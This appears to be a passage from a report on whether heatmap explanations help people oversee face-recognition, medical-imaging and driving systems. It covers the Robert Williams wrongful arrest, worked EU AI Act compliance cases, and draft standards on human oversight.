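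Averaging an algorithm's ratings with a person's could improve on the algorithm alone, even when the person had an AUC of 0.855 and the algorithm 0.947. For most people who were further behind, the average was worse than the algorithm alone. The researchers estimated this limit on how far behind a person can be using the same ratings that they used to demonstrate the benefit, so it needs testing on new ratings.

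The method also requires the person to judge the faces independently, but in a police search the reviewer sees a candidate only because the software selected it. The police could at least hide the similarity scores and ranking until the reviewer has recorded a judgement.

### Heatmaps of two faces

There is hardly any evidence on whether heatmaps help people check a face match. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown reviewers a heatmap of the two faces they were comparing and counted the false matches they caught.

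Developers usually evaluate their methods in other ways. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025) uses deletion and insertion tests on parts of the face. *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (2026) examines written reasons for selected difficult pairs of photos. One wrong decision seemed to result from a second face in the photo and the angle of the main face. The paper suggests that written reasons can expose such problems, but notes that a plausible reason does not establish that two photos show the same person.

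In *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to compare heatmaps from a fair face-recognition model and a biased one. The training data for each biased model showed one group, either light-skinned or dark-skinned people, only from the front. When the bias concerned dark-skinned faces, participants chose the fair model 52.8% of the time, which is close to guessing. When it concerned light-skinned faces, they chose the biased model 58.1% of the time. The heatmaps did not reliably reveal the bias and sometimes misled people. Participants did not have to decide whether two faces matched, so the study does not show whether heatmaps help with that task.

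*Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching* (Wazzan, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested a task much more like a face search. Analysts use TraffickCam, a search engine for hotel rooms, to find where traffickers photographed their victims. It returns a ranked list of similar rooms, many from the wrong hotel. The researchers randomly assigned 54 people to use it with or without heatmaps showing which parts of two rooms contributed most to their similarity.

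Participants submitted a ranked list of hotels. The list scored 1 if the right hotel came first, 0.5 if it came second and 0 if it was missing. On hard searches, the average score was 0.69 with heatmaps and 0.63 without, not a statistically significant difference. Confidence did not differ significantly either. The analysis left out seven people who had heatmaps available but never used them, so the comparison was no longer strictly randomized.

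A heatmap could still help. For one pair of rooms, it highlighted the decorative cloths across the beds, and a closer look showed that their stripes differed. A reviewer could check a highlighted scar or ear in the same way. But people may find it harder to compare two noses than two striped cloths, especially in poor footage.

### Robert Williams

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A face recognition search had returned his driving-licence photo as a likely match for a man on the shop's security video. The search report included a warning that the match was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. A security contractor who had seen the video but not the theft itself then picked Williams from a set of photos. White (2024) reports in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that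 the city later agreed to pay Williams $300,000.

According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the lawsuit alleged that a detective left out facts that the judge needed when deciding whether to approve the arrest. The city settled without admitting liability. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) includes the police rules that Detroit agreed to follow:

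| Rule | What it would have meant for Williams |
|---|---|
| Face searches only for certain violent crimes and the most serious home break-ins | No search for a shoplifter |
| No photo lineup based on a match alone, and only eyewitnesses may take part | The contractor could not have identified him |
| No arrest based only on a match and a lineup | Police would have needed other reliable evidence |
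| A second examiner and a supervisor must approve each lead | More people would have checked the match |
| The report must list flaws in the image and accompany any warrant request | The judge would have seen reasons for doubt |

Most of these rules would have protected Williams even if every reviewer had believed the match. The approval rule is weaker because, as with the AI Act's two-person check, the same lookalike can mislead every reviewer. If two reviewers each accepted 21% of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept the same false match only about 4% of the time, but their mistakes are probably related.

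The report must also state how many other photos of the candidate are in the database. This gives investigators something they can check without understanding the network. If the database holds five photos of a man and the search ranks only one of them highly, the match is more doubtful.

A heatmap would probably have changed little. *Bridging Human Concepts and Computer Vision for Explainable Face Verification* (2024) presents a method that colours the parts of a face that a network treats as similar or different. Its maps marked some areas as different even when both photos showed the same person, and some as similar when they showed different people. An examiner with such a map of Williams would still have had to decide which differences mattered. A heatmap that highlighted a hat or a shadow might have raised doubts, but the officers went ahead despite a written warning.

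### Lay people and everyday images

Experiments with ordinary photos can recruit far more people than trials with police or doctors. Nguyen and colleagues (2021) tested 320 lay people and 11 experts on everyday objects and dog breeds. According to Wazzan and colleagues, heatmaps did not improve participants' performance, and made it worse on the harder task of telling similar categories apart. Comparing two similar faces is also a task of that kind.

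*HIVE* (Kim et al., 2021) tested nearly 1,000 people on heatmaps from Grad-CAM and the patch-based network BagNet, and on explanations from two prototype models, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. The explanations made people trust predictions even when they were wrong, and did not help them tell right predictions from wrong ones. Some of the models were interpretable by design, so the problem is not limited to post hoc explanations.

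*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the prototypes' similarity scores and grouped the prototypes in a way the models do not. These are fair reasons to doubt the results for prototypes, but they do not explain the poor results for Grad-CAM.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, found that the usefulness of explanations depended on the task. They showed 1,150 people examples of a model's behaviour and asked them to predict its answers on new images. Heatmaps helped when the model told huskies from wolves by the background, and some helped people learn how a model identified leaves. Heatmaps did not help people understand a model's mistakes on a varied collection of everyday photos. A mistake about an object's shape or texture may be harder to point to than a shortcut that occupies one part of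 the image.

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) reports more success with explanations that link parts of a photo to matching parts of reference photos. It calculated the accuracy of a team in which the software handles the images it is confident about and people judge the rest. If $w$ is the share of images the software handles, the team's accuracy is

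$$A_{\text{team}}=w\,A_{\text{software}}+(1-w)\,A_{\text{people}}$$

Suppose the software handles 800 of 1,000 images and gets 95% of them right, while people handle the other 200 and get 80% right. Together they are right 92% of the time, but nobody checks the 40 images that the software confidently gets wrong. This may be acceptable for sorting bird photos, but not for deciding whom to arrest.

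### Drivers, remote operators and pilots

For a driver, even one second spent on an explanation can decide whether the car stops in time. If $v$ is the car's speed, $t$ the time before braking and $a$ the deceleration, the stopping distance is

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 50 km/h, a driver who brakes after one second at 8 metres per second squared stops in about 26 metres. Taking another second to look at a heatmap adds 14 metres. If a child steps out 30 metres ahead, the driver who brakes after one second stops in time, but a driver who first looks at the heatmap hits the child at about 45 km/h.

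Much of the research on automated driving therefore studies whether drivers can take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews how much time drivers have to take over, how long they take and how well they perform. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) used a simulator to measure how reaction times and the quality of takeovers depend on drivers' awareness of the situation and spare mental capacity. These measurements don't show whether an explanation helps a driver notice that a detector is wrong.

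A short spoken explanation before a car acts can help the driver. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2015) tested such messages in a simulator with automatic braking. People drove better after hearing a reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", than after hearing only what the car was doing. They drove most safely after hearing both, but also had more negative feelings. The messages described the road and did not explain how a network had recognised the obstacle.

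Remote operators may have more time, particularly if the vehicle has stopped. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) asked people to manage several unmanned vehicles with software that recommended which vehicles and routes to use. Participants performed better when the software also showed its reasoning and uncertainty, without taking longer to respond. The software did not interpret images, so the result may not apply to a vision system that misclassifies a plastic bag as a rock.

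Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared two displays for helping pilots deal with ice on an aircraft. One showed where the ice was, and the other told the pilot what to do. Both helped the 27 pilots when the information was accurate, but when it was wrong, pilots did worse than with no display, especially if the display had told them what to do. This supports EASA's emphasis on brief, relevant information in the cockpit, but the experiment did not test explanations of a vision model.

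### After an accident

Investigators can spend weeks or months studying a crash that a driver had seconds to respond to. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The system switched between labels such as "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time the label changed, it discarded the record of her previous movements, which it needed to predict her path.

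Investigators found this in the system's recorded outputs, without needing a heatmap. To learn why a network chose a particular label, they could compute heatmaps for the recorded images, alter the highlighted parts and run the network again. They could repeat the test on images of other people pushing bicycles to find out whether the fault was likely to cause another crash.

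## Meeting each legal duty: two worked cases

A company that sells a high-risk vision system in the EU will need technical documentation showing how the system meets the AI Act's requirements. The Act lets the company choose its methods, but trials have given little reason to rely on heatmaps alone.

| Duty | What can serve it | What a provider could file | What no present method can do |
|---|---|---|---|
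| Inform the deployer | Instructions giving error rates by site and patient group, and the heatmap's limits | Tests at outside hospitals or on poor images; tests of the attribution method on this network | Reveal every shortcut that nobody has thought of |
| Enable correct interpretation | An account of what a score means at the chosen threshold; a heatmap as a pointer | A test of whether users can say what the score and the colours mean | Show reliably why one image got its score |
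| Keep overseers aware of automation bias | Training on real mistakes; hiding the output until the overseer has recorded a judgement | Overseers' accuracy on the system's mistakes, with and without its output | Ensure that people who know about the bias resist it |
| Enable overseers to override | A control for rejecting the output, and enough time to use it | The share of wrong outputs corrected and of right ones overridden | Signal reliably which outputs to override |
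| Explain a decision to the affected person | A written account of the output's role and the other evidence | Logs and a template that help the deployer write it | Tell the person reliably why the network gave that score |

The last duty falls on the deployer, so a provider can only make it easier to meet.

*Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), from the German engineering association VDE, describes oversight as a risk control that the provider must implement and verify, so a screenshot of a heatmap would not be enough.

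The duty on overriding depends least on explanations. Gaube and colleagues point out that overseers need the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and that intervening has to be feasible in the circumstances. A radiologist with 40 scans waiting may have a reject button and a faithful heatmap but no time to use either.

### The X-ray classifier

Suppose a company adds Grad-CAM heatmaps to a pneumonia classifier whose last layers have grids of 7 by 7 cells. The instructions for use could describe the heatmap like this:

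> The heatmap marks areas that raised the pneumonia score, but not areas that lowered it. It cannot show whether the software responded to cloudy lung, a rib or a tube. Each cell covers about 5 cm of the chest, so the map cannot pinpoint a small lesion. A bright area over the lungs does not mean that the score is right. If the software misses pneumonia, the map may not mark the diseased area. In our tests, radiologists who saw the heatmap did not correct significantly more of the software's mistakes than those who saw only the score.

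The company would need evidence from its own network to support these sentences. It could train a copy of the network to rely on a hospital tag, as Adebayo and colleagues did with X-rays of hands, and report how often the heatmap marked the tag. It would also have to report how often the heatmap marked the tag for a copy that ignored it.

Radiologists will probably find the error rates more useful. Suppose the software catches 90% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. Among 1,000 patients on a ward where 30% have pneumonia, it flags 340, 270 of them correctly (79%). In a clinic where 2% have pneumonia, it flags 116 patients per 1,000, only 18 of them correctly (16%). Training should begin with this calculation, using the hospital's own pneumonia rate.

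Next, radiologists should study mistakes the software has made, including confident ones with convincing heatmaps. Knowing where a system tends to fail may also make oversight less tedious. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check 82 student answers that an AI had graded. Participants often checked every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they looked for mistakes where they knew the AI was weak, or concentrated on borderline grades. A radiologist has to read every X-ray, but could look twice at the kinds the software often gets wrong.

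Training alone will not satisfy a sceptical regulator, since the AI misled clinicians in the knee study despite similar preparation.

### A test with planted errors

To test whether radiologists catch the software's mistakes, the company has to show them some. These should be real errors the software made on old X-rays whose diagnoses doctors have since confirmed. If the researchers changed a correct score to a wrong one, the wrong score would have no genuine heatmap to go with it.

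Suppose 30 radiologists each read 200 X-rays, of which the software misread 20. The company randomly assigns ten of them to work without the software, ten to see its score and ten to see the score and the heatmap. It doesn't tell them how many errors to expect. Langer and colleagues suggest comparisons of this kind, in which an experiment shows which form of explanation best supports oversight. The results might look like this:

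| | No software | Score | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct readings when the software was wrong | 150 of 200 (75%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 124 of 200 (62%) |
| Correct readings when the software was right | 1,620 of 1,800 (90%) | 1,728 of 1,800 (96%) | 1,710 of 1,800 (95%) |
| Mistakes in all | 230 | 152 | 166 |

In this invented result, the software prevents many mistakes overall, but it lowers radiologists' accuracy by 15 percentage points on the X-rays it scores wrongly. The heatmap reduces that loss to 13 points, but lowers accuracy by one point on the X-rays the software scores correctly.

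The company could not even be sure of the two points. One radiologist's readings tend to resemble one another, so 200 readings by ten people contain less information than 200 readings by 200 people. If each radiologist reads $m$ of the misread X-rays and the correlation between one person's readings is $\rho$, then $n$ readings are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}=\frac{200}{1+19\times0.05}\approx103$$

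independent ones. With a correlation of 0.05, the heatmap's effect is 2 points, give or take 13. The company could file this as evidence that radiologists correct roughly 60% of the software's mistakes, but not as evidence that the heatmap helps them do so.

The Act sets no pass mark for judging whether 60% is good enough, so the company should choose one before the test and record why, to avoid justifying the result in hindsight. It might require, for example, that on cases the software gets wrong, radiologists using it are no more than five percentage points less accurate than radiologists working without it. The software in the example would fail, and the company could then try hiding the software's score until the radiologist has written down a first impression.

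A hospital could check how many of the software's mistakes its radiologists correct by adding a few old X-rays to their normal workload each month. It would have to keep the planted cases out of patients' records and tell staff in general terms that it was doing this.

### The face search

A face search needs less explanation of the network and better records of what people did with its output. Suppose police search a million custody photos for the man who robbed a shop, and stop someone who turns out to have been at work at the time. They could truthfully tell him something like this:

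> We compared an image from a shop's camera with one million custody photos. The software returned three people whose similarity scores were above our threshold, and you ranked second. Even with good images, a search of this size returns about one wrong person on average at that threshold. This image was poor because the eyes were only 24 pixels apart, and the software's supplier recommends at least 60. Two officers compared the photos without seeing each other's answers. Both thought the ears and hairline matched, and one noted that the nose looked wider in the video. We had no other evidence when we stopped you.

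The man can dispute almost every sentence of this explanation. His lawyer could ask why the police used an image below the supplier's recommended size, or what the officers thought of the wider nose. The last sentence may matter most, because the AI Act forbids police from basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the output of such a search. The police might reply that the stop had no such effects, or that they also relied on the officers' comparison. The lawyer can contest those answers only if the man knows the police had no other evidence.

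The letter leaves out the similarity score because readers could mistake a number such as 93 for a probability of guilt. The expected number of strangers is easier to understand and harder to misuse.

National law can restrict the right to an explanation, and a brief stop may not have effects serious enough for Article 86 to apply. Police who want to give an explanation anyway need the right records. For remote biometric identification, Article 12(3) requires the system's logs to cover at least the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. It does not require them to include the threshold, the image quality or the reviewers' reasons, so a police force should ask its supplier to add these. Each reviewer should also write down their reasons before learning the other's decision.

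Separate written reasons matter because two reviewers can each leave the checking to the other. When Gaube and colleagues applied their oversight framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between two formally designated overseers. The same could easily happen when two officers compare one pair of photos. Their agreement would then look like strong evidence even though neither had looked closely.

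A heatmap would add little to the letter. It might show that the man's eyes and nose raised the similarity score, but he could not use that to dispute the match. In *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, Krutský, Němeček and colleagues propose that an explanation for the subject of a decision should be easy for a layperson to understand and should suggest what could change the outcome. Such a suggestion is useful to someone refused a loan, who can reduce a debt. Someone wrongly matched to a robber needs to challenge the evidence, and changing his appearance would not help him do that.

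The police should disclose a heatmap if an analyst made it by covering parts of the image and it shows that the score depended mainly on a cap or a shadow. That would be a specific reason to doubt the match.

### What practitioners and researchers report

Practitioners mostly complain that they do not know what would count as compliance. Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025), in *From Regulation to Interaction*, interviewed eight experts in law, compliance and AI between December 2024 and March 2025. Several wanted clearer standards from the EU. Others said that few companies have staff who can use explanation methods properly, or that common tools such as SHAP are too technical for most users. Two thought that making a model easier to interpret reduces its accuracy.

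Some of the experts feared that vague rules would encourage companies to do only the minimum needed to comply, and one predicted "superficial explanations just to meet regulations". A heatmap is an obvious candidate for such an explanation because it is easy to add. Several interviewees recommended regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out ways of complying under a regulator's supervision, and some preferred separate rules for each sector.

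Dhaini and colleagues approached 50 people to find these eight interviewees. Seven of the eight worked in the private sector, mostly for consulting, software or AI research companies, and none was listed as working for a hospital or police force. The interviews are therefore better evidence of the problems suppliers and their advisers expect than of the problems overseers have.

Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. Their paper, *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, is the most detailed attempt to match explanation methods to the Act's duties. It examines software under development for intensive-care units that predicts how much longer each patient will need to stay, which helps doctors decide whom to move when beds run out. The software does not read images, but it displays a kind of heatmap to explain its predictions. The rows are the five measurements,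 such as vital signs, that most influenced the prediction, the columns are the preceding hours, and the colours show whether a value lengthened or shortened the predicted stay.

Hummel and colleagues link this display to several duties:

| Article of the AI Act | What they think the explanation can do |
|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Reduce the risk that doctors accept predictions uncritically |
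| 13, transparency | Help doctors interpret the output and rely on it appropriately |
| 14, human oversight | Help people monitor the system while it is in use |
| 27, assessment of the impact on fundamental rights | Contribute to the documents the hospital needs |

The first row is the most doubtful. Hummel and colleagues write that local explanations have the potential to make doctors more critical, but they did not test this, and the trials of heatmaps on medical images suggest that explanations often do not have this effect. They also acknowledge that an explanation can describe how a recommendation arose but cannot show whether it is right. Two of the five authors belong to the company developing the software, so the team knew the system unusually well but also had an interest in finding its own methods useful.

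The Hummel team makes a stronger point about patients. The Act mainly governs the duties of providers and deployers to each other and to the authorities, and barely covers what a doctor should tell a patient. An explanation adapted to the patient could help with that conversation. It would also be useful for X-ray patients, who usually have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

Krutský and colleagues say it is disputed whether the Act requires explanation methods at all, but they think providers should use them anyway, partly because auditors need to understand how a system works. They consider faithfulness essential for every audience and regard an unfaithful explanation as useless at best. Faithfulness is hard to achieve for vision models, since no attribution method has passed every test of it.

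### Where the technical standards stand

The legislators left much of the detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Companies do not have to use them, but under Article 40, a system that conforms to a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers.

Standards also affect who checks a face search system. Under Article 43(1), a provider that has applied harmonised standards to its biometric system may assess its own compliance. Otherwise, it needs an outside assessment. If the standard on oversight is weak, a provider could therefore approve its own inadequate safeguards.

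The first standard listed, in October 2026, was EN 18286, which covers quality management in companies that provide high-risk systems (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*). The standards that matter most for explanations are still drafts. In February 2026, VDE expected a single standard to cover logging, transparency and human oversight, but these subjects now have separate parts.

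Part 1 covers logging and could determine how much a police force can reconstruct about an old search. National members received the draft of Part 1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for comment in May. Part 2 covers transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes Part 2 as requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector, so it is unlikely to discuss heatmaps in detail. No public draft of Part 2 appears to have come out by early December 2026.

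Part 3, on human oversight, is the most relevant to both cases. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards institute published the draft on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. DIN lists its headings, which include:

- awareness of automation bias, followed by a separate item on testing for it;
- support and training material for interpreting outputs;
- functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output;
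- for remote biometric identification, technical measures to block identifications that nobody has reviewed, and mechanisms to keep reviewers independent.

None of the headings mentions heatmaps or any other explanation method. The item on testing could have more effect than a rule about heatmaps. The Act requires only that providers enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, and a training slide might be enough for that. If the final standard requires companies to measure the bias, a provider that follows it would need something like the test with planted errors. CEN and CENELEC could still weaken or remove the testing item in response to comments.

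International standards provide vocabulary and advice. ISO and IEC published a technical specification on explainability, TS 6254, in September 2025. Singapore Standards eShop's *ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025* (2025) describes it as covering explanation methods and which objectives they suit. A company could use it to justify choosing Grad-CAM or a concept-based explanation, but following the guidance would not prove that radiologists catch more errors.

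The other international documents are similar. iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025) gives a common vocabulary for disclosing information about AI systems but does not prescribe how to make them transparent. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025) is draft guidance on human oversight, whose comment period ended in February 2026. For medical devices, iTeh Standards' *FprCEN ISO/TS 24971-2* (2026) is draft guidance on risks specific to machine learning, such as bias and poor data, but it leaves the existing risk-management requirements unchanged.

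The people these standards are meant to protect may find it hard to follow the drafting. The European Ombudsman raised this with the Commission in late November (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A patient group that wanted its own copy of the draft on human oversight would have had to pay DIN at least €105.20.
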